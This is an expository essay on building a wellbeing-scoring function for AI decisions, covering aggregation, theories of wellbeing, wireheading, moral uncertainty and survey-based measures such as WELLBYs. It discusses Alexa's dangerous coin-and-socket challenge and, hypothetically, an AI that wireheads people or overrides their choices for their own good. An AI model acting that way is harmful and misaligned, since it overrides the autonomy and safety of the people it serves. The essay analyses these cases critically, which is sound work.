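# Building a general-purpose wellbeing function for AI decisions

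## What a wellbeing function is and what it would have to do

A general-purpose wellbeing function is a rule that gives each action open to an AI system a number for how much better or worse off the action would leave people. The idea appears under this name in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, and one of his illustrations is a near-accident. In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa replied that she should plug a phone charger about halfway into a wall socket and touch a coin to the exposed prongs. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, puts the failure down to a missing estimate: Alexa had apparently found the challenge on the internet, and nothing in the system tracked what the suggestion might do to a person who followed it. His illustrative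 function, W, supplies the estimate:

W(You touch a coin to the exposed prongs of a plugged-in charger.) = −6

A system with access to that number could drop the suggestion and look for one with a higher score.

Nobody was harmed. The girl's mother, who was beside her, shouted at the device and later wrote that her daughter was too smart to try such a thing (Deseret News, 2021). The −6 is the score of a situation in which a person touches live metal, whereas Alexa spoke a sentence to a child with a parent close by. The effect of that action on anyone's wellbeing depends on how likely the child was to obey. Hendrycks defines the function over actions but gives it situations to score, so scoring an action requires a forecast of the situations it could lead to.

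An Amazon spokesperson told CNBC after the fact, in a story that NBC DFW ran, that the error had been fixed. If a company fixes errors one at a time as people report them, someone has to encounter each danger first. A general function is attractive because it would also give low scores to dangers nobody had listed.

A wellbeing function is easy to confuse with several other functions in this area that also return numbers. In machine learning, a reward function produces the number that a system learns to maximize, which may track points in a game or raters' approval. A utility function, in the economist's technical sense, represents one person's preferences. The philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics* that one thing has greater utility than another if and only if the person prefers it, whether or not it is better for them. Economists also use "utility" to mean wellbeing,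 and Broome thinks this double use has caused mistakes and advises philosophers to drop it. A social welfare function combines the wellbeing of many people into one number. It can be part of a wellbeing function, but something else must first produce a number for each person.

### From an action to a score

Hendrycks's definition doesn't specify how the function works. The most systematic plan for specifying this comes from welfare economics. Matthew Adler's *Measuring Social Welfare* describes a framework for judging government policies with three components: a measure that gives each person a wellbeing number in every possible outcome, a rule for ranking the resulting lists of numbers, and an "uncertainty module" for policies whose outcomes are uncertain. Adler recommends the framework for large choices, but an assistant like Alexa would have to go through much the same steps before saying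 even one sentence.

The system must first predict which outcomes might follow from each action and how probable each one is. Adler describes an outcome by listing some attributes of each person, such as income, health and leisure, in each period. He notes that nobody could write down a full description of how the world would go, even with a computer's help. Anything left off the list affects the score only through the attributes that are on it. If friendship is left off, for example, losing a friend changes the score only if it also affects something listed, such as health or income.

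Next, the function must score each person's wellbeing at each time in each outcome. This requires an account of what wellbeing is (pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship) and a way to estimate it from evidence. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) stress in *Positive AI* that wellbeing can't be observed directly. Technology companies usually measure things like time on a site, which is simple to count, as The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* notes, but a sense of meaning or the quality of a friendship is hard to infer from a user's interactions with one app.

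The function would also have to produce a great many scores. Hendrycks borrows an estimate from the psychologist Paul Bloom that a seventy-year life holds about half a billion waking moments, if the psychological present lasts about three seconds. If eight billion people each live that long, one outcome contains about 4 × 10¹⁸ moments, not counting those of anyone born later. No system will score these one by one. A workable function would have to score longer stretches, such as years, or score only the people and times that the action changes.

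The function then has to combine one person's scores into a single figure for that person's life. The obvious rule is to add them, though there are others. Philosophers distinguish between the two levels. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Broome's *Weighing Lives* uses "temporal" wellbeing for how a person fares at a particular time and "lifetime" wellbeing for how the whole life goes. Adler's measure can skip the scores for particular times, because it takes a description of the entire life and returns one number.

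After that comes the combination of different people's figures into one figure for the outcome. A plain sum gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight, while other rules give extra weight to the worse off. Hendrycks has since published a formula with adjustable weights. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, suggests that an AI should evaluate outcomes by

S = Σ c(i) · w(i),

where w(i) is the wellbeing of entity i, whether human, animal or artificial, and c(i) is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much of the AI's own identity that entity carries. Set every weight to 1 and the formula becomes the utilitarian sum. Set it to 1 for oneself and 0 for everybody else and it becomes egoism. Hendrycks is explicit that the equation is agnostic about what wellbeing is. The formula can be this short because it leaves the measurement of w entirely to others, and the choice of c is a large ethical question in its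 own right.

The order in which a function combines times and people can change its result. For example, one person might have a wellbeing of 2 in the first year and 8 in the second, while another has 8 and then 2. If the function adds up each life first, both people total 10 and neither is worse off. If it combines people within each year first, one person is far behind in each year. A rule that gives extra weight to the worse off would then rate this outcome below one where both people are at 5 throughout, whereas it would rate the two outcomes equally if it added up each life first. The order makes no difference if the function simply adds everything together.

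All of this yields a score for one outcome, and most actions have several possible outcomes. The standard way to handle the uncertainty is to take the expected value: multiply the score of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In symbols, if action *a* leads to outcomes with scores G₁, G₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

V(a) = p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + …

"Expected" here means a probability-weighted average, which may be a result that can never occur. A fair coin toss that gives two units of wellbeing on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of one unit (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0), though no toss gives one. Broome uses this case to show that judging options by their expected value is a substantive choice, because it makes the toss exactly as good for a person as one unit for certain. He finds it quite plausible that the certain unit is better.

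Finally, the system compares the actions. It might take the one with the highest score, or it might use the scores only to rule out actions below some limit and choose among the rest using another objective. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues for making human flourishing a technical target, but it warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise and wants individuals and communities to decide which goals a system pursues for them. This is a strong objection to an AI that imposes its top-scoring action on people, but a weaker one to scoring itself, because a system that kept separate scores for health, friendship and autonomy would still have to act. Unless it handed the decision back to the person concerned, its choices would trade these goods off at some rate.

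### What the textbook leaves open

Hendrycks names three questions that anyone building a wellbeing function has to take a stance on. The first is how to evaluate short-run pains, such as studying or exercising, that lead to long-run happiness, which is a question about combining scores over time. The second is how much the happiness of future people should count, which is a question about combining scores across people. The third is what attitude an AI should take to risk, which determines whether expected value is the right rule. The online version of the chapter, *Happiness*, has a review question on the difficulties of building such a function, and its model answer mentions long-term and risk-adjusted wellbeing.

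Changing what the function scores would not remove these questions. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI objective that measures human power, meaning people's ability to pursue a wide variety of goals. They suggest this might be safer than an objective based directly on utility. They still had to decide how to treat time, inequality and risk, and they chose a long-term aggregate that is averse to both inequality and risk.

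Answering the questions would not be enough, because the forecasts could still be wrong. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that wellbeing changes slowly compared with the cycles in which developers optimise AI systems. A developer may have revised a system many times before the effects of the original version show up in anyone's life.

### Scales, zero and averages

What a score of −6 tells us depends on the kind of scale used. An ordinal scale only ranks things. If touching the prongs scores −6 and putting the coin in a pocket scores 0, then the pocket is better, but we can't tell by how much. A score of −600 for the prongs would give us the same information.

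On an interval scale, the relative sizes of the differences between numbers are also meaningful. In Celsius, for example, the step from 20 to 40 degrees is twice the step from 10 to 20, and it is still twice as large in Fahrenheit (36 degrees against 18). Economists call such scales "cardinal". According to Broome, two sets of numbers carry the same information exactly when the formula au + b, with a positive, turns the first set, u, into the second. The size of the unit and the position of zero are therefore arbitrary, but the ratios between differences are the same in both sets.

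A system that uses expected values to choose under uncertainty needs a wellbeing function with an interval scale, because a function that only ranks situations is not enough. Suppose one action leads to 5 for certain and another leads to 2 or 7 with equal probability. The expected values are 5 and 4.5, so the certain action is better. Replacing the 7 with 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order, so an ordinal scale permits it, but the gamble's expected value rises to 6 and the gamble becomes better. Doubling every original number and adding 3, which an interval scale permits, gives expected values of 13 for the certain action and 12 for the gamble, so the certain action is still better.

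Combining different people's wellbeing scores also requires that the scores be comparable between people. Adler's framework works with any theory of wellbeing that meets this one condition. Without it, a builder could multiply one person's scores by ten and leave everyone else's unchanged. No fact about wellbeing would rule out the change, even though it could reverse the ranking of outcomes.

The minus sign in −6 raises a separate problem. An interval scale has no natural zero, so −6 might mean "bad for the person" or only "lower than some other things". The function therefore needs a neutral level, the point at which a moment or a life is neither good nor bad for the person who has it. Often its position makes no practical difference, because if every option leaves the same people alive for the same years, moving the zero changes all the totals by the same amount. But the position matters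 when an action affects how long someone lives or who exists. For example, three years at 4 add up to 12 and two years at 5 add up to 10, so the longer life looks better. If the zero moves up by 3, the totals become 3 and 4, and the shorter life looks better even though neither life has changed.

### A student's choice

One example involves most of these difficulties. A student can change nothing and have a wellbeing of 6 in each of the next four years, or take a demanding course and have a wellbeing of 4 in the first year. The course then leads to a wellbeing of 8 in each of the remaining three years with probability 0.7, or 5 in each with probability 0.3.

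| Choice and outcome | Probability | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Take the course, and it pays off | 0.7 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Take the course, and it does not pay off | 0.3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table gives more information than any real adviser would have. Someone has already made the forecasts, reduced each year to one number and left out everybody except the student. But which choice is better still depends on whether a hard year at the start counts for as much as a good year later, whether wellbeing three years away counts for less than wellbeing now, and how much weight to give the 0.3 chance that the student is below 6 in all four years.

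## What counts as a person's wellbeing

A score of 6 for a student's year could measure how pleasant the year feels, how far the student gets what they want, or how much knowledge, friendship and so on the year contains. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) defines three corresponding kinds of theory of wellbeing. Hedonistic theories hold that the best life for someone is the one that is happiest for them. Desire-fulfilment theories hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theories hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. The difference matters to a builder because each kind of theory calls for different data, and the theories sometimes imply different answers about which action leaves a person better off.

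### Pleasure

Hedonism comes with something close to a specification. Bentham (1789), in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, valued a single pleasure or pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge an act, he also considered the chance that a pleasure will lead to further pleasures and the chance that it won't lead to pains. His procedure is to add up the pleasures the act produces for one person, subtract the pains, repeat this for everyone else affected, and sum the balances. Bentham didn't expect anyone to do this before every decision, but he thought real deliberation could come closer to it or further from it.

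In *Methods of Ethics*, the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends, at least implicitly, as desirable. He rejected the idea that pleasure is whatever feeling we try to hold on to. People want tickling to stop, for example, though it is hardly painful. On Sidgwick's definition, only the feeling counts toward wellbeing, whatever caused it, and nobody else can overrule the person about how it feels at the time.

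A hedonist function would take as input a forecast of how good or bad each person's experiences will feel to them. Health, income and marriage would affect the score only through the feelings they cause. Parfit doubts that the pleasures of quenching a thirst, listening to music and reading a tragedy have any distinctive quality in common. He describes a variant, preference-hedonism, on which one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. A function built on this variant would need people's comparisons between experiences rather than measurements of how intense their feelings are.

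### Desires

On the simplest desire theory, what is best for someone is whatever best fulfils all their actual desires. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* traces desire theories to the intuition that we shouldn't judge a person's life by goals completely alien to their own. The simplest theory is also convenient for machines, because people's choices and requests provide a lot of evidence about what they want.

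But the simplest version counts too many desires. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting him to be cured. The stranger later recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. The theory implies that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, which he finds implausible. A narrower version, which he calls the Success Theory, counts only desires about one's own life. Even on this version, if I want not to be deceived, a deception I never discover is bad for me. So the function would need information about what people want and whether the world matches it, including facts those people will never learn.

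Actual desires can also be mistaken. Sidgwick gives the example of wanting champagne that is sure to disagree with the drinker, and adds that things often turn out worse than we expected when we wanted them. He considered defining a person's good as what they would want now if they accurately foresaw all the consequences of every course open to them and could fully imagine each one. Murphy (1999) describes a type of theory that keeps a person's actual desires except those they would lose if better informed. Both approaches require the function to predict what someone would want if better informed, which can't be read directly from a record of past purchases or clicks.

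It isn't clear how much information would be enough, either. Griffin (1998), in the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, discusses John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count blades of grass in lawns. The man accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is useless, and he makes no logical error, but he still wants to count. Griffin thinks few of us would say that fulfilling this desire enhances his life. We could require that a desire come from a proper appreciation of its object, but then the nature of the object matters much more than the desire, and the theory starts to turn into a list of things that are good for people.

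### Lists of goods

Parfit suggests that the good things on an objective list might include knowledge, rational activity, being a good parent and awareness of true beauty. The bad things might include being deceived, manipulated or deprived of liberty. A list can also include pleasure, as long as pleasure isn't the only item.

James Griffin's list contains deep personal relationships, understanding, accomplishment, enjoyment, and a group made up of autonomy, liberty and basic capabilities. He reached it by asking what people would want once informed, so a theory based on informed desires can produce much the same list as a rival list theory. Skelton (2011), in *Griffin, James Patrick (1933- )*, describes a person who is simply unmoved by accomplishment. Griffin replies that this person lacks understanding. Skelton thinks this makes Griffin's view as insensitive to individual differences as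 the list theories Griffin had rejected.

A function built on a list would take as input the facts of each person's life and a weight for each item on the list. Martha Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) suggests that choosing the weights is the hard part. She names ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation, play, control over one's environment and practical reason, which means being able to form a conception of the good and plan one's life. She argues that reducing them to a single numerical scale distorts them, and that a nation can't make up for a lack of one by providing a large amount of another. A wellbeing function that returns one number puts all the capabilities on a single scale and lets a large amount of one make up for a lack of another.

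Nussbaum offers her list as a minimum that a just society owes its citizens, not a full theory of wellbeing. The list also concerns what people are able to do rather than what they actually do. In an example she borrows from the economist Amartya Sen, a fasting person and a starving person are in the same nutritional state, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. A wellbeing function that measured only nutrition would give them the same score.

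### Cases that separate the theories

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) contains the best-known test of hedonism. Nozick imagines a tank in which you would float while scientists sent signals to your brain through electrodes, making it seem that you were finishing a brilliant novel or getting to know a new friend. You could choose your experiences in advance, but while in the tank you wouldn't know you were there. Nozick expects us to refuse to plug in for life. He argues that we want to actually do things, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with a reality that nobody has manufactured.

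If Nozick's experience machine really offers the most pleasant life, hedonism implies that plugging in is best. Under the Success Theory, the answer depends on the person: staying out is better for someone who wants real friends, but plugging in might be better for someone who doesn't care whether their friends are real. Nozick wouldn't accept this, because he held in 1989 that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. That view is closer to a list theory.

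Desires are a worse guide to wellbeing when people have adapted them to bad conditions. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of social conditioning. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but denies that it could be the only thing that matters, since this man plainly isn't doing well.

In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes women she met who were in a similar position. They were severely malnourished and lived in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India, in a village without reliable clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much more discontented and were asking the local government for clean water, electricity and a health visitor.

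A function that subtracted points for unmet desires could have scored this programme as a harm, and one that measured contentment might have done the same. A hedonist can fairly reply, though, that better hygiene prevents a good deal of pain, and Nussbaum adds that the women were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back. The informed-desire theory does better, because anyone who learns what dirty water does will probably want clean water. A list that includes health counts the programme as a benefit from the start. Nussbaum still thinks we should consider what people want, because ignoring it would show too little respect for their experience. She expects her list to agree in many respects with what informed people would desire.

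An AI system could create adapted preferences as well as encounter them. Sidgwick thought one of the worst effects of some kinds of conduct was to make people want what is less good for them more than what is better for them. Someone in this state may live contentedly until death, so a lack of complaints or regrets wouldn't prove that the system had helped.

Some people knowingly choose to suffer for the sake of a project. Parfit repeats Griffin's example of Freud, who refused painkillers near the end of his life because he preferred thinking in torment to being confusedly euphoric. If we go by pleasantness, Freud chose wrongly. Preference-hedonism implies that he chose well, because he got the state of mind he preferred. Sidgwick held that when people choose the less pleasant of two states, they prefer something about the conditions under which the feeling arises, so he would probably have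 said that Freud's preference wasn't for a feeling. Desire theories straightforwardly imply that Freud chose well. A list theory could go either way, depending on how much weight it gives to clear thought against pain. If it uses the same weights for everyone, it might imply that he chose wrongly.

The man who counts grass can bring all three theories into conflict at once. Parfit adds that the man could make great progress in a useful part of applied mathematics. Suppose that an AI could help him count, steer him into mathematics or plug him into an experience machine. Suppose also that he would enjoy the machine most and mathematics least, but that even when fully informed he wants to count grass and wants the machine least of all. With invented scores from 0 to 10, and a list on which achievement and knowledge weigh more than pleasure, the results might look like this:

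| Action | Hedonism | Informed desire | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug him into the machine | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Help him count grass | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Steer him into mathematics | 4 | 3 | 9 |

### The wireheading argument

Wireheading means bypassing the usual ways of becoming happy and producing happiness directly. The textbook chapter *Happiness* traces the word to early discussions of wiring an electrode into the brain's pleasure centres, and notes that people now use it for drugs too. The fear is that a powerful AI with the task of making people happy would wirehead everyone. The argument has three premises:

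1. A person's wellbeing consists of pleasure.
2. The system takes whichever available action produces the most wellbeing.
3. Directly stimulating people's brains is available and produces the most pleasure.

It follows that the system stimulates people's brains. Anyone who wants to resist the conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

The experience machine is the standard argument against the first premise, but people might refuse the machine for reasons other than valuing reality. One reason could be status quo bias, the tendency to favour one's present situation because it is the present one. To test this, Felipe De Brigard asked people in 2010 to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. Many chose to stay, and their answers depended on what sort of real life awaited them. In 2014 Dan Weijers asked people to choose for a stranger, in a version designed to remove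 status quo bias, and their answers were much more evenly split than answers to Nozick's original.

These results weaken the argument that pleasure can't be all that matters because we would refuse to enter the machine. They don't establish hedonism, since someone who stays in a machine out of attachment to a familiar life also cares about something besides pleasure. Nozick has a second case that status quo bias doesn't explain so easily. He asks whether we would wish for our children a life of great satisfaction in which their friends only pretend to admire their work and their partners are secretly unfaithful. This seems a poor life to wish on a child, even though nobody has to leave a familiar life behind.

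A system that maximised fulfilled desires instead of pleasure might still addict people to something it could easily provide. Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug that is neither pleasant nor painful but leaves you every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and that you have a lifetime's supply. If wellbeing is the sum of fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, the injection has made your life better. Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to be an addict, so the injection no longer counts as an improvement.

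The second premise depends on how the designer builds the system. *Expected Utilitarianism* (Roff, 2020) argues that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, follows the same logic as hedonistic utilitarianism. The comparison is helpful for understanding the reasoning, but the reward belongs to the system, and maximising it means maximising human pleasure only if somebody sets it up that way. Roff suggests that constraints on an AI's actions may be a simpler remedy. A system that used wellbeing scores only to rule out harmful actions would not need to find the most pleasant action.

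The third premise is a factual claim, and Sidgwick gives a reason to doubt the usual evidence for it. He observed that exciting pleasures can motivate people out of proportion to how pleasant they are, so a person who would do anything for another pulse of current may not be feeling the greatest pleasure available. Bentham's procedure would also count against the electrode any later pleasures that people lose because of it. But these objections apply to crude electrodes. A device that could supply any experience would be much harder to surpass in pleasure, and a powerful AI might be able to build one, so I would not want a design to rely on the third premise being false.

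### Autonomy as a component

The textbook chapter offers another defence, which is to put autonomy on the list of goods. If freely shaping and planning one's own life is a crucial part of wellbeing, imposing an experience on someone will rarely, if ever, make their life better. This is a strong reason not to wirehead people by force, but it gives little reason to refuse someone who freely asks for the electrode.

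The chapter then raises a worry about its own proposal. If every other good depends on autonomy and happiness, so that knowledge or friendship counts only when a person chooses and enjoys it, it is unclear whether the proposal still includes a variety of goods.

Parfit suggests a composite theory, in which wellbeing depends on both what a person has or does and whether they enjoy it. Knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty may have little or no value for someone who takes no pleasure in them, and pleasure in many other things has no value either. One way to model this is to multiply a score for how worthwhile an activity is by a score for how much the person enjoys it, so that a zero on either gives a total of zero. If two people both enjoy their work at 5, but the work itself scores 8 for one and 2 for the other, the totals are 40 and 10. Enjoyment is necessary in this model, but the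 total also depends on how worthwhile the work is. Choice could be necessary in the same way. The other goods would become redundant only if choice and enjoyment determined how much a thing is worth as well as whether it counts.

A designer would still have to decide how strongly to protect autonomy. Skelton quotes Griffin's view that autonomy is valuable to everyone, but that it might make a particular person so anxious that he would be better off without it. If autonomy is one weighted item among several, a large enough gain in the others will outweigh it, and the AI will sometimes override people for their own good. If it is an absolute limit, the AI will respect a person's choice even when a slight interference would prevent a disaster.

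Nussbaum's focus on capabilities avoids part of this problem. She wants governments to give adults the means to be healthy and then leave the choice to them. An AI that followed this approach would get credit for offering the grass-counter a place in mathematics, but not for forcing him to take it. But a person who had excellent options and never used them would score as well as someone who flourished. Nussbaum concedes that capabilities would be pointless if people never used them.

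### Acting without settling the theory

Philosophers haven't agreed on a theory of wellbeing, and a designer can't wait until they do. One option is to act only where the theories agree. Sen describes a rule of this kind, in which one way of life is better than another if it has more of some valued thing and no less of any other. He applies the rule to several goods within one account, but a designer could apply it to theories and prefer one action to another when it is better according to at least one theory and worse according to none.

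This rule is enough for the clearest cases. Touching a coin to live prongs is painful and damages health, and hardly anyone who understood it would want it, so it is bad on every theory. But the rule leaves many options unranked. Each of the three actions in the table above comes first on one theory, so the rule can't rank any of them against another. The system would need a default, such as asking the man or leaving him alone, and that default would decide all the hard cases.

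Building the function only from goods that count under every theory has a similar problem. Health and friendship are good candidates, because people usually enjoy and want them, and they appear on most lists. But if the actual-desire theory is included, the function would have left out clean water for the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme arrived, when they needed it most.

The alternative is to give each theory a weight, perhaps the designer's probability that it is correct, and average the scores. This always produces an answer, but the answer depends on probabilities that nobody knows how to establish. With equal weights, the averages are 3.7 for the machine, 6.3 for counting grass and 5.3 for mathematics, so counting grass scores highest. If the objective list has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, the averages become 2.6, 5.0 and 6.8, and mathematics scores highest.

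The result also depends on the units. Hedonism doesn't specify how many units of pleasure are worth one fulfilled desire. If we multiply the hedonist scores by ten and go back to equal weights, the averages are 33.7 for the machine, 24.3 for counting and 17.3 for mathematics. The machine now comes first, although no theory's ranking or probability has changed. Putting every theory on a scale from 0 to 10 hides this problem without solving it, because it assumes that the same amount is at stake in the choice under every theory.

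Newberry and Ord propose handling uncertainty between moral theories with an imaginary parliament. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. A designer could adapt this to theories of wellbeing. The parliament doesn't need a common unit the way an average does, but someone has to write its rules, and different bargaining rules could lead to different decisions about the grass-counter.

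## Whether wellbeing can be measured on one scale

A builder who chooses one theory of wellbeing no longer has to convert pleasure into fulfilled desires, but still needs a number for each person. Most available numbers come from asking people how they are, which survey researchers do in three main ways.

### Ways of asking

The simplest measure of wellbeing is a single question. The UK's Office for National Statistics asks "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and people answer from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) lists three companion questions on the same scale, about how worthwhile people find the things they do, how happy they felt yesterday and how anxious they felt yesterday. To answer the first question, a person has to think of some parts of their life, judge them against some standard and turn the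 judgement into a whole number, which is all the survey records.

In experience sampling, people report how they feel in the present moment, so they have much less to remember. In 2010 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth and Daniel Gilbert published a study of 2,250 adults who had installed a phone app. The app contacted them at random moments of the day to ask how they felt, what they were doing and whether their mind was on it. The average of one person's answers estimates how that person felt over the whole period, as long as they don't tend to ignore the app when they are busy or miserable.

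The day reconstruction method is a compromise between the two. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues introduced it in 2004 in a study of 909 employed women in Texas. Each participant divided the previous day into episodes, such as the drive to work or lunch with a colleague. She noted when each episode began and ended, what she was doing and who was there, and then rated how strongly she had felt various emotions during it, from 0 to 6. An episode's "net affect" is the average rating for positive emotions minus the average for negative ones. Episodes are weighted by length, so a woman who spent two hours at +3 and one hour at −1.5 would average 1.5 over the three hours.

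These methods don't measure the same thing. A hedonist would prefer the second and third, which record feelings close to when they occur. Life satisfaction is a person's judgement about their life, and it can differ from the sum of their feelings over time because people remember some moments better than others. None of the three would detect that a contented person's friends are only pretending to like him, which matters on some desire theories and most objective-list theories.

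Some wellbeing measures suit an AI system better than others. Van der Maden and colleagues think that a system needs continuous, context-sensitive measurements to respond properly and in time. A yearly survey question doesn't provide these. Experience sampling comes closer, but a system that asked people how they felt after every piece of advice would soon annoy them.

### How far the answers can be trusted

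A reliable instrument gives similar results when nothing has changed. Alan Krueger and David Schkade tested this in 2008 by giving 229 women the same questionnaires two weeks apart. The correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.59 for life satisfaction and 0.64 for net affect from the day reconstruction method. A correlation of 1 would mean that the women compared with one another in exactly the same way both times. Some of the women's lives had presumably changed in those two weeks, so these figures probably understate the reliability of the questions.

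This is good enough for comparing large groups but poor for advising one person. If scores in a population have a standard deviation of 2 points and all the disagreement between the two weeks is error, the typical error in a single life-satisfaction answer is about 1.3 points (2 × √(1 − 0.59)). That is larger than the one-point gap between the student's 6 for staying put and 5 for an unsuccessful course. Averaging over a thousand people reduces the typical error to 0.04 points.

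Validity, which means measuring the right thing, is harder to check because nobody has a better gauge of wellbeing to compare the answers with. Researchers look for agreement with other evidence. In 2010 Andrew Oswald and Stephen Wu used answers from about 1.3 million Americans to estimate life satisfaction in each state, adjusting for personal characteristics. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.6 with a separate ranking of the states based on factors such as climate, crime and commuting. People's answers also tend to move in the expected direction when their lives change. HM Treasury cites a UK estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by 0.46 points, on top of the effect of the lost wages. It cites another that going from moderate to mild loneliness raises life satisfaction by 0.7 points, though the causal evidence is weaker for loneliness.

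The Treasury has less confidence in estimates of small changes, such as a few extra trips to the cinema, and thinks a one-off event is likely to affect life satisfaction scores only if the survey takes place very soon afterwards. This is a problem for AI decisions because most of what an AI assistant does for someone in a day probably has an effect closer in size to a trip to the cinema than to losing a job.

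The Treasury also gives a case where two valuation methods agree on an order but not on amounts. One study estimated how much flooding had lowered the life satisfaction of customers of the water company Anglian Water, and the guidance converts the results into money. The other method used people's answers to questions about reducing the risk of a flood. Both rank sewage inside the home as worst, followed by water inside the home and then sewage outside it. But the life-satisfaction figures make sewage inside the home about nine times as bad as sewage outside (£145,220 against £16,375), while the other method makes it about fourteen times as bad (£101,500 against £7,200). The Treasury suggests that the amounts differ because one method used real floods and the other a hypothetical risk. A system that only had to rank the three floods could use either method, but one deciding how much to spend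 on preventing each would have to choose between them.

### The price of a point

Governments already use life satisfaction as a single scale for wellbeing. The unit is the WELLBY, or "wellbeing-adjusted life year", which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0–10 scale for one person for one year. A programme that raises one person's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years produces 0.4 WELLBYs.

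HM Treasury recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. The central figure is the midpoint between two estimates.

The lower estimate starts from the value the government already places on a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), or a year in full health, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. The Treasury takes people without health problems to average about 8 on the life-satisfaction scale, and assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead. A QALY is therefore worth seven points for a year, and one point for a year is worth £70,158 ÷ 7, or £10,023.

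The higher estimate is based on how much income would buy the same satisfaction. It uses a study by the economist Daniel Fujiwara in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so an extra pound matters less to richer people. Fujiwara's coefficient is 1.25 on a 1–7 scale. The Treasury converts this to 1.96 on the 0–10 scale by multiplying it by 11/7, because one scale has eleven possible answers and the other has seven. It then divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96 to get £15,649.

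Even the conversion between scales involves a choice. The Treasury's formula converts the top answer on the 1–7 scale to about 9.7 on the 0–10 scale. If the conversion instead matched the top and bottom answers on the two scales, the multiplier would be 10/6 and the estimate would fall to about £14,700. Neither conversion is obviously right, because the right one depends on what people mean by the highest answer.

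The Treasury doesn't seem to have changed the WELLBY's monetary value since 2021. HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*, the government's main guide to assessing spending proposals, keeps the WELLBY and refers readers to the separate wellbeing guidance for its value. When the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, was asked in June 2026 whether she planned to update that guidance, she cited the 2021 document and announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026). *Wellbeing and the Budget*, an October 2026 brief from the World Wellbeing Movement, a campaigning charity, criticises departments for using the guidance in a limited and inconsistent way.

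An AI that used WELLBYs would inherit two assumptions that the Treasury states. One is that the points are evenly spaced, so going from 3 to 4 is worth as much as going from 7 to 8. The other is that a one-point change means the same for everybody.

### What each calculation needs

Some uses of a wellbeing score don't need both assumptions. The table shows what each operation requires of the scale and which changes to the numbers would leave the result the same.

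| Operation | What the scale must provide | Harmless changes to the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking sure outcomes for one person | Order | Any relabelling that keeps the order |
| Taking expected values for one person | Comparable differences | A new zero or a new unit |
| Summing over a fixed group of people | Comparable differences in a common unit | A new zero for each person, or one new unit for everybody |
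| Summing when the number of people changes | All of the above, and a neutral level | One new unit for everybody |

The first row applies when each outcome already has a single score. If the system has to calculate that score by adding up a person's wellbeing across years, differences in wellbeing must be comparable even when nothing is uncertain.

In the earlier example, the student's choice depends heavily on the spacing. Staying put totals 24 points over the four years. The course totals 28 if it works out and 19 if it doesn't, so its expected total is 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 19 = 25.3. That is 1.3 points more than staying put, a difference worth £16,900 at the Treasury's central price.

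Now suppose that a reported 8 stands for 6.5, while 4, 5 and 6 stand for themselves. The order of the answers is unchanged, because 6.5 is still more than 6. But the expected total for the course falls to 0.7 × 23.5 + 0.3 × 19 = 22.15, which is 1.85 less than the total for staying put. Staying put becomes the better choice once a reported 8 stands for anything below about 7.4, which would happen if each step between 6 and 8 were about 30% smaller than the steps lower down. The student could answer consistently every year without revealing whether the steps differed in size.

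### Can relabelling reverse the results?

The economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang think the spacing problem undermines a great deal of happiness research. Many surveys ask people to choose between a few categories, such as "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy", and researchers then number the categories and compare averages. Take two invented groups:

| | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average, scored 1, 2, 3 | Average, scored 1, 2, 5 |
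|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 65% | 25% | 2.15 | 2.65 |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 30% | 2.10 | 2.70 |

With the usual numbering, A is happier on average. If being very happy is much better than being pretty happy, B is happier. We can't tell from the answers which numbering is correct.

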